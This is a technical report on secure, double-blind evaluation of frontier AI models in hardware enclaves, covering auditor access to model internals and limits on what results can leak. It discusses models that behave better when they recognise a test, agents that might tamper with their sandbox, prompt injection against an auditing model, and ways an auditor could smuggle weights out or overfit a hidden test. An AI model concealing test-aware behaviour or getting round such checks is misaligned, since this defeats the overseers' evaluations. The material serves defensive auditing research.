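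AVERI encrypted the prompts, and only AVERI decrypted the replies, which its staff then marked. The full text of the replies therefore left the enclave, whereas the general design that Trask and colleagues describe sends the evaluator only aggregate results. In the running case, the full replies take up 2.1 megabytes, while the aggregate count takes up 11 bits. The extra disclosure hardly mattered in AVERI's evaluation because the model was already on sale.

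| Test | Model | Questions | Where it ran | Who could read the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute, 2024 | GPT-2 (public) | Five from CAMEL-bio (public) | Microsoft Azure | The researcher who proposed the test |
| AVERI, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (secret weights) | AILuminate reserve prompts | Google Cloud | AVERI |
| Singapore's institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (secret weights) | The institute's private prompts | Google Cloud | The institute |

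Nobody has published Gemini's scores from the evaluation. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a small amount of quantitative data. The public therefore can't compare Gemini's results on the unseen prompts with its results on prompts it may have trained on, which would have been the best evidence that keeping the prompts secret made a difference. AVERI took no payment for the work. Its policy is to refuse cash from leading AI companies, but it accepts free API use from several, including Google DeepMind.

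### Google's role in the chain of trust

Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, supplied the enclave's operating system and verified the attestation report. AVERI also had to accept operating-system builds that outsiders can't reproduce and some proprietary code that it couldn't inspect. Trask and colleagues acknowledge all of this and say that rewriting the program to use only open-source parts was too much work for the project.

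AVERI was therefore hiding its prompts from Google, which operated the enclave and had the physical access that attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop need. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". More accurately, Google could have seen them only by attacking its own enclave or hiding a leak in code that AVERI couldn't read.

There is no sign that Google did either. The arrangement also protects well against a more likely problem, in which prompts are logged by accident and someone later trains a model on them. The uninspected code weakens that protection slightly, because server software often sends usage data back to its owner. A neutral cloud company would have been a better operator for AVERI, but Google would then have had to put its weights in another company's data centre.

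The intermediary wasn't fully independent either. Andrew Trask, the paper's first author, lists OpenMined and Google as affiliations, and half of its 30 authors work at Google. This matters less because PySyft is open source, so outsiders can check what it does.

The tests also do not verify the identity claim, since nothing in the design connects the weights in the enclave with the weights that serve customers. For a model already on sale, an evaluator could partly check this claim with little effort by sending everyday prompts to both the enclave and an ordinary customer account, then running the two-sample test on the replies.

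### Lawyers and code reviewers

Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was people, because the legal agreements and the code review took more effort than the computing, as in 2024. They don't say how long either took, but OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* credits Google's security, legal and engineering staff with engaging seriously with the new system, a lot of attention for a test of one small model.

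An earlier OpenMined project suggests that the legal work can be reduced. In 2023, outside researchers studied whether the video site Dailymotion recommended highly suggestive videos more than others, and found no such bias. They wrote their code using mock data. After Dailymotion approved the code, it ran on the company's real data, which the researchers never saw. Beers and Toner report that this arrangement avoided the need for extensive legal review. However, only Dailymotion had secret data, and it could read the researchers' code, whereas in the Gemini tests both sides had secrets and some of the code was secret too.

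If Google and AVERI test another model on the same system, they can probably reuse most of the contract and recheck only the code that has changed. But if every developer builds its own system, each auditor will have to start again with each company.

### Access to internals inside an enclave

The Gemini evaluators could not see the model's internals. An enclave could in principle let auditors examine these too, because their tools can work on the weights inside it without the auditors holding a copy. Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, has designed such a system. The design follows Tlaie and Farrell (2025), *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, a paper on how to give outside evaluators deeper access securely. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists four kinds of access that the design offers.

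| Access | What the auditor does | What it can help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | Copies activations at chosen layers | Whether the model recognises a test without writing that down |
| Steering | Changes activations while the model runs | How the model behaves when a particular trait is weaker or stronger |
| Expert-routing analysis | Records which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handle each token | Whether dangerous prompts take a different route from harmless ones |
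| Input gradients | Measures how small changes to the input would change the output | Which words in a prompt had the most influence on the reply |

Steering is simple arithmetic. An auditor could run the model on prompts where it seems to know it is being tested and on prompts where it doesn't, then average the activations for each group at one layer. The difference between the averages is a direction $v$. During a new test, the auditor replaces the activations $h$ with

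$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the averages are $(3, 1)$ for the prompts it recognises and $(1, 2)$ for the others. Then $v = (2, -1)$. With $\alpha = 1$, activations of $(4, 0)$ become $(2, 1)$. If the model breaks more rules after this change, its good behaviour may have depended partly on knowing that it was in a test. This is the kind of experiment that Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to run.

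Activations and gradients can expose weights, so Pour Demain's design controls what the auditor may export. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a very similar architecture, with a standard interface that gives auditors measurements but no raw weights, and a choice of three ways to divide trust between the parties. It describes the enclave technology as ready for production, which seems optimistic given the recent attacks on the chips. It is more cautious about the interface, which still needs to be built and tested.

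### Pour Demain's test on GLM-5.1

Pour Demain has tried part of the design on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its predecessor, GLM-5, is the same size and uses about 40 billion weights per token, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. The test ran on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs with vLLM and vllm-lens, a tool from the UK institute for reading a model's internals. McCann-Sayles and Verma work with Tinfoil, the company whose enclaves Pour Demain used.

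The enclave made the model 33% to 38% slower with the tool attached and about 7% to 11% slower in ordinary serving. The lower figure in each range is for GLM-5.1. The higher figures match the timings below, which seem to come from another setup.

| How the model ran | Without enclave protection | With it | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording switched off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
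| Recording switched off, tool attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

A GPU does the arithmetic, but the computer's main processor has to send it hundreds of separate instructions for each token. To save time, vLLM records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. The tool copies the activations with hooks, small pieces of Python code that run with each layer. A replay happens entirely on the GPU without Python, so the hooks would never run. The tool therefore switches the recording off, and the processor goes back to sending every instruction separately.

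An enclave slows each of those instructions. The GPU can't read the processor's protected memory, so all data between them passes through a shared staging area in encrypted form. Once the data is on the GPU, the arithmetic runs at nearly full speed. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports that one instruction on a newer GPU, the B300, takes 7.4 microseconds without protection and 26 with it. If a token takes 500 instructions, the protection adds about 9 milliseconds per token. With a recording, which needs only one instruction, it adds about 0.02 milliseconds. The H200s that Pour Demain used have a smaller delay per instruction, with the same cause.

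The middle row of the table supports this explanation. Switching off the recording without attaching the tool produced an overhead of 33.1%, so the hooks can account for only a few percentage points. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off the recording only for the layers the auditor wants to read.

The enclave is not the main source of the slowdown, although the percentages make it look that way. Switching off the recording made the model about 3.6 times slower even without an enclave. If the million tokens in the running example take an hour to generate on an ordinary server, then at the ratios in the table they would take about 1 hour 7 minutes in an enclave, 3 hours 31 minutes with the tool but no enclave, and 4 hours 52 minutes with both. Any of these times would be practical for an auditor, especially one that needs activations for only some of the prompts.

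The overhead for ordinary serving is less certain than the 7% to 11% range suggests. Trask and colleagues put it below 5% for the Gemini tests, but they took that figure from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements. Verma and Drean, of Tinfoil, found about 1% with software tuned for enclaves. With unmodified vLLM, they found about 30% on a busy server and over 100% on one handling few requests, though they generally ran each inference setting only once. Tinfoil runs its own models in enclaves, so it has little reason to exaggerate the slowdown. Phala similarly attributes such differences to optimizations that slow serving down in an enclave. One vLLM setting normally saves about 3 milliseconds per token but adds about 4 in an enclave.

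Auditors can expect a larger slowdown when they fine-tune a model. Verma and Drean found that enclaves slowed LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, by 30% to 32%. Training all the weights slowed less, by 18% to 21%, because the GPU does more arithmetic for each instruction it receives.

### Larger models, agents and unwilling parties

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and the ones that exist. For double-blind tests, part of that gap is model size. The Gemini tests used a model small enough for one GPU. Pour Demain's test used a much larger model, but it measured speed and didn't involve two parties with secrets to protect. The largest models may need several machines with encrypted connections between them.

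Connections between GPUs are a weak point. According to Verma and Drean, the H100 and H200 leave these links unencrypted, even in protected mode, and instead block outside access to the group of GPUs. Someone who could tap the links might read activations. The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links. The 2024 team also warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could reveal something about the model, which encryption alone would not prevent.

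None of the tests involved agents, which use tools, run commands and often need websites or software downloads. The double-blind design depends on approving code beforehand and closing every route out of the enclave. An agent writes new code as it works, so neither party could approve all of it in advance. The auditor could copy the tools and a simulated network into the enclave, but both sides would then have to check a much bigger system, and the agent might find a flaw they had missed.

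Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with such tests, because if a model tampered with its weights or its sandbox, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the run would halt. But attestation normally records the software present at launch. Stopping a model partway through would require measuring the system continuously while it ran, which the Gemini tests didn't try.

Everyone in these trials also wanted them to succeed. Both sides must approve every program, so either can stop a test. Beers and Toner note that model owners could reject any question in every deployment of OpenMined's system so far, and they suggest laws that would require companies to comply with important research. The European Commission's power to demand access might serve this purpose, but the Commission has no published double-blind tests.

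An uncooperative auditor could write a marking program that encodes pieces of the weights in its results, or use steering and gradients to collect measurements that help it rebuild a layer. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 team reports asking anyone to attempt this. Either team could test this without risking a real model by loading an enclave with worthless weights, hiring skilled attackers to play the auditor, and counting how many weights the attackers recover.

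## Limiting what results can carry out

An auditor's marking program could hide pieces of the model's weights in its results. A proof or an enclave would not prevent this, because each protects the computation but someone still has to receive the result. An egress limit, a rule that fixes what and how much may leave a test, limits how much of the weights could leak this way. It works even if nobody understands the auditor's code, because it applies only to the output.

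### The ceiling on a result

If a run can end in $N$ different outputs, it can release at most $\log_2 N$ bits. For example, a thief looking for one of 10,000 possible PINs can at best halve the list with each yes-or-no answer, so the search can take 14 answers ($\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$). This limit applies to any program, including a hostile one, as long as a simple filter at the enclave's exit rejects everything except the $N$ agreed outputs.

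Two runs with $N_1$ and $N_2$ possible outputs have $N_1 N_2$ possible combined outputs, so the number of bits they can carry adds up. If the auditor in the running example ran 100 tests and got a count from each, the counts could carry at most about 1,100 bits, even if the auditor rewrote the program after every run.

The table shows the most data that one run of the 2,000 prompts could leak, and how many runs a thief would need to copy all 400 gigabytes of weights.

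| What leaves the enclave | Most it can carry | Runs needed to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | 3.2 trillion |
| Total count, 0 to 2,000 | 11 bits | about 290 billion |
| A verdict on each prompt | 2,000 bits | 1.6 billion |
| Text of the replies | about 2.1 megabytes | about 190,000 |
| Full logits | 262 gigabytes, or about 16 without the redundancy | 2, or about 25 |
| Activations from every layer | 1.3 terabytes | 1 |

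The logits have two figures because each genuine list of 131,072 logits is computed from only 8,192 activations. A hostile program could instead fill the same table with pieces of the weights, so the 16-gigabyte ceiling holds only if the filter removes the redundancy before release.

Text also has some redundancy. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used a language model's predictions to compress chatbot conversations to 18% of their size, and to about 9% after fine-tuning the model on similar text. The running case's replies would shrink to between 0.2 and 0.4 megabytes. An enclave could compress the replies and cap its output at that size. This would leave a thief less room to take weights out, because weights are generally harder to compress than prose. Decompression requires exactly the same predictions at both ends, so the rounding differences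 that complicate replay could make the text unreadable.

The 400 gigabytes is not a firm lower limit either. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that thieves can shrink the weights before sending them. At four bits per weight, the model in the running case would take up 200 gigabytes, which halves most of the figures in the last column. The count would still need about 145 billion runs.

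Hardware can also enforce a cap. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose hardware that limits the bandwidth out of the isolated network zone where the weights are. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. In the running case, a line of 100 kilobits per second could send all the replies in about three minutes but would take about a year to send the weights.

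### Copying and imitation

The ceiling limits how much of the weights a thief can copy, but not how useful the released bits are to someone who already has a good model. The replies amount to about five millionths of the size of the weights, yet a rival could use them for distillation.

Rinberg and colleagues tested how much ability one model can pass to another in a few bits. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, attempted a problem and then asked ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 answered them, and Haiku tried again. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had failed, Haiku corrected between 7% and 72% of its answers, depending on the test. But much of this improvement came from the extra thinking. On a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku corrected 23% with Opus's answers and 19% when it answered its own questions. Opus could also see the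 correct solution when it replied. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ten bits can transfer much skill, but a rival with thousands of verdicts or replies would receive far more information.

Even a one-bit answer can reveal whether a developer trained on a certain book, which could decide a lawsuit, or whether it uses a certain technique, which could save a rival months of experiments. Both sides therefore have to approve the question as well as the size of the answer.

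### Formats, budgets and group sizes

A fixed output format makes the ceiling enforceable. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a protocol for running safety tests in enclaves, releases a single aggregated result. The format has to be exact, because a rate of 10% stored as a 64-bit number takes up 64 bits where the count needs 11, and a hostile program could hide a message in the last decimal places. The filter should also compute any hashes that accompany a result, because a hostile program could put 32 bytes of the weights in a 32-byte hash field.

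Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper on checking AI agreements between rival states, describes another safeguard. Each side brings its own computer into an isolated room, both computers calculate the result from the same data, and nothing leaves the room unless the results match. If one computer adds a hidden message, its result won't match the other's. The method suits states that trust no common chip maker, but it needs guards, inspections and two sets of hardware.

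A query budget limits the number of runs as well as the total bits. The number of runs matters because several harmless results can together reveal a detail that no single one does. Suppose the auditor's program counts violations over all 2,000 prompts and gets 200, then counts again without prompt 57 and gets 199. The model must have broken the rules on prompt 57. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests limiting the rate of API queries if gradual extraction of a model proves to be a realistic threat.

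Some systems don't report results for groups below a minimum size, so that no result describes a single person or prompt. A minimum of three would not have prevented the subtraction above, because both groups were large, so a minimum size needs to be combined with a query budget or a rule against groups that overlap almost completely. A minimum size also fails when every member of a group has the same outcome. If three out of three replies break the rules, the result reveals that each one does.

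Human review works best before the run, as in the 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2. A reviewer who checks the results afterwards can spot a leaked system prompt or a person's address in the replies, but is unlikely to notice a message hidden in the choice of words. Once both sides have approved the program and the format, the filter should release the result automatically, so the developer can't suppress a bad score.

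### Keeping activations inside

Activations are far too large to release under any useful size limit, so the best control is to analyse them inside the enclave and release only the conclusion. Suppose the auditor wants to know how often the model detects that it is being tested. One layer's activations for the last token of each prompt would come to about 33 megabytes. A program in the enclave could instead measure how far each prompt's activations point in the "this is a test" direction and release only the number of prompts above a threshold, which takes 11 bits.

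This requires the auditor to know in advance what to measure. An auditor who is still exploring needs to look at intermediate results. Bing and colleagues' system addresses this by giving each piece of data in the enclave one of five sensitivity labels, from raw data to data cleared for release. Anything computed from several pieces takes the strictest of their labels, and only functions on an approved list can lower it. The user sees only cleared values. The approved functions in their prototype remove personal details from text and add noise to statistics. They weren't designed to protect model weights, so auditors would need their own functions.

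If raw activations must leave the developer's systems, the developer can limit how many tokens they cover. Someone who has a matrix's inputs and outputs for 100 tokens knows how it acts on at most 100 of its 8,192 input directions, or about 1.2%. The limit has to cover all audits of the same model together, since two auditors with 4,096 tokens each could pool their data and solve for the whole matrix. Even a small share of the directions could matter if ordinary text uses some much more than others.

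### An auditor in a box

*Auditor-in-a-Box* (2026) combines several of these limits in a working prototype. An open-weight language model acts as the auditor inside an enclave. The two parties first write a plan in which each step is either a short program or an instruction to a named model. Both sign the plan and then send their encrypted data to the enclave, which runs only the steps in the plan.

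In the prototype's example, a user submits a batch of chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share concerns work. The prototype checks that the question fits the agreed policy. The model then sorts the messages, and a final filter blocks personal details, raw text and groups smaller than three before the company receives the totals.

The same design could check an AI company regularly. An auditor might have the enclave answer one yes-or-no question a week, such as whether the company trains its model on the model's written reasoning. The output filter would be ordinary code that can release only one bit per answer, so a year of answers could carry at most 52 bits, whatever happened inside the enclave.

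A language model will sometimes raise a false alarm, so the design includes appeals. The accused party can correct a detail in the data, such as a typing error that caused the alarm, and run the check again. It can also propose a second question, for example to show that what looked like a public figure's name belongs to an internal product. Both happen inside the enclave under signed instructions. The design assumes that a wrongly accused party can always find evidence to clear itself, which seems optimistic, because the evidence may be secret or may never have been written down.

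A public ledger records every plan, verdict and appeal, including rejected appeals, to stop a dishonest party from making small edits until the alarm goes away. For each successful appeal, the ledger also records a summary of a few words written by the model in the enclave. This undermines the one-bit limit, because a six-token summary can carry about 100 bits at 17 bits per token. A fixed menu of ten reasons would need fewer than four bits.

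Because the auditing model is openly available, a dishonest party can practise on its own copy until it finds a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in the data that makes the model give the answer that party wants. *Auditor-in-a-Box* suggests choosing at random among several models and letting each side add a private filter that looks for such instructions. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a similar enclave auditor that gives only yes-or-no answers, relies on a signed transcript that would contain the injected instruction. This helps only if someone entitled to read the transcript does so later.

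A hostile model could also raise a false alarm on purpose whenever the company uses a certain technique. The appeal would clear the company, but the other side would already have learned that the company uses the technique. A majority vote among models from several organisations would make this harder.

The prototype isn't ready to handle real secrets. Anyone can sign in to the demonstration as both parties and see both sides' data, the data may disappear if the enclave restarts, and nobody with a real motive has tried to break it. A signed plan shows only that the agreed check ran. The company could be carrying out the forbidden activity on other machines, so *Auditor-in-a-Box* has human auditors return periodically to inspect the whole system.

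### Test sets that wear out

Results can also leak the auditor's secrets. A developer that gets a score for each new version of its model gradually learns about the test, even if it never sees a question. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes this problem in its discussion of evaluation methods and cites the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning competition that had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. The competition's organisers acknowledged the risk.

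An attacker can work out some of the answers to a test of 2,000 yes-or-no questions from scores alone. The attacker submits sets of random answers, each of which gets about half the questions right, and reverses every answer in any set that scores below half. The attacker then takes a majority vote among the sets for each question. With 100 submissions, the vote should get about 57% of the questions right, and with 1,000 about 71%, although the attacker knows nothing about the subject. On new questions, the attacker would still get only about 50% right.

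Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a scoring rule that resists this. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$ and remembers the best error rate reported so far, $R_{t-1}$. If submission $t$ has an error rate of $r_t$ on the hidden test, the organiser reports

$$R_t = \begin{cases} r_t \text{ rounded to a multiple of } \eta & \text{if } r_t < R_{t-1} - \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

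Suppose the step is one percentage point and the best reported violation rate is 10%. A new version with a rate of 9.6% gets the old answer, 10%, while one with a rate of 8.7% gets 9%. The random submissions in the attack would mostly get the same answer, so the attacker couldn't tell which ones to reverse.

Blum and Hardt's proof counts bits. The reported rate can improve only about $1/\eta$ times, so a complete record of the reports on $t$ submissions fits in

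$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\log_2\frac{4t}{\eta}$$

bits. With a one-point step and 100,000 submissions, that is about 2,600 bits, compared with 1.1 million for exact counts. The fewer bits the developer receives, the fewer different models they could have led it to build, and the less likely it is that one of those models does well on the test by luck.

In Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, the Ladder's reports stayed close to the true scores, while ordinary scores drifted away from them. On submissions to a real competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the organiser's method. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker for a test as small as the one in the running case. With 2,000 prompts and 100 submissions, it ensures with 99% confidence only that the report is within about 26 percentage points of the true rate. Halving that error takes roughly eight times as many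 prompts.

The Ladder is also weaker against a participant with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. This matters less in audits than in open competitions, because auditors usually know which developer they are dealing with.

Reporting several scores is a bigger problem for audits, because a regulator may want separate figures for biology, cyberattacks and self-harm. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that a model can then set a new record under many different weightings of the scores, and each record reveals something. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of random combinations of two models. In one version of the attack, the attacker saw only new overall records. In the other,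 the attacker saw the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The attacker's final entry came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials with overall records and 95% with task scores.

Ordinary developers may never do anything like this. Allouah and Duchi cite a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little serious overfitting, and leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development. An auditor who expects to retest the same developer many times should still report a single total score, or use a separate set of prompts for the detailed scores.

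### Noise that hides a single prompt

Differential privacy, which the section on proofs mentioned as a protection for training data, can also protect test questions. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two test sets that differ in one prompt. A scoring method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

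When $\varepsilon$ is small, every result is almost equally likely with either test set, so nobody can learn much about any one prompt from the score.

For a count, the usual method is to add random noise $x$ from the Laplace distribution, whose density is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,e^{-\varepsilon |x|}$$

Adding Laplace noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$ to the count gives $\varepsilon$-differential privacy because replacing one prompt changes the count by at most 1. The noise stays within $3/\varepsilon$ of zero 95% of the time. When the auditor releases several scores from the same prompts, their values of $\varepsilon$ add up.

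| $\varepsilon$ for each score | Noise in the count (95% of the time) | Noise in the rate, out of 2,000 prompts | Total $\varepsilon$ after 100 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | within 3 | 0.15 percentage points | 100 |
| 0.1 | within 30 | 1.5 percentage points | 10 |
| 0.01 | within 300 | 15 percentage points | 1 |

For a single audit, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ works well. A true count of 200 would come out between 170 and 230 about 95% of the time, an error of up to 1.5 percentage points. That is close to the 1.3-point margin, at the same confidence level, that comes from having only 2,000 prompts. With the same noise, 100 audits on the same prompts give a total $\varepsilon$ of 10, and $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, which is too large for a useful guarantee. More careful accounting lowers the total somewhat, but auditors would do better to write new prompts. The noise is also pointless if the developer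 can read the prompts in its own logs, so it should be used with double-blind tests.

Noise does almost nothing to protect the weights. A small amount can hide one prompt because one prompt hardly affects the count, but replacing the model could move the count from 0 to 2,000. Noise large enough to hide that change would also hide the answer the regulator wants, so the developer has to rely on the bit ceiling and the query budget.

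The parties also have to agree on who generates the noise. If the developer's program generated it, the developer could subtract 30 violations and attribute the difference to chance. The enclave can combine random numbers from both sides so that neither controls the noise.

### Timing, crashes and error messages

The ceiling has to cover everything the recipient can observe, including when a result arrives. A program that can delay its answer by any whole number of seconds up to an hour has 3,600 options, so the timing can carry 11.8 bits, more than the count itself. Cankaya's design passes results through equipment that sends them on in batches or at random times. In the running case, the enclave could release the count at noon on an agreed day.

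A crash is also an output, so a test that can end in a pass, a fail or a crash can release 1.58 bits instead of 1. Cankaya warns that a device can leak one bit each time it fails on purpose, and proposes an agreed limit on failures, with an investigation if a device exceeds it. Over 100 runs, a program that can crash on any run could send 100 bits through the pattern of crashes alone. With a limit of three crashes, it could send about 17. Each rerun of a failed test should count as a run.

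Such a limit is hard to set because a failed check looks the same whether the cause is an innocent fault, such as a stray cosmic ray, or an attempt to cheat. A limit set too low would produce constant accusations. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to measure how often honest systems fail and to agree in advance on how an investigation would proceed.

Error messages can leak much more than crashes. When a program fails, it typically prints the line of code and the data that caused the error, and that data could be a secret prompt or a block of weights. A message of 1,000 characters can carry about 8,000 bits, four times as many as a verdict on every prompt. The filter should replace every message with the same "failed" code. This makes faults harder to diagnose, but the parties can find most of them beforehand by running the program on mock files.

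These limits don't stop someone who watches the machine instead of the results. *Agentic Witnessing* lists leaks through the processor's cache timing and power consumption, and argues that yes-or-no answers and irregular network delays leave little for an attacker to use. That is plausible for an attacker on the network, but the server's operator can measure the processor directly, so the operator's honesty still matters however small the released result is.
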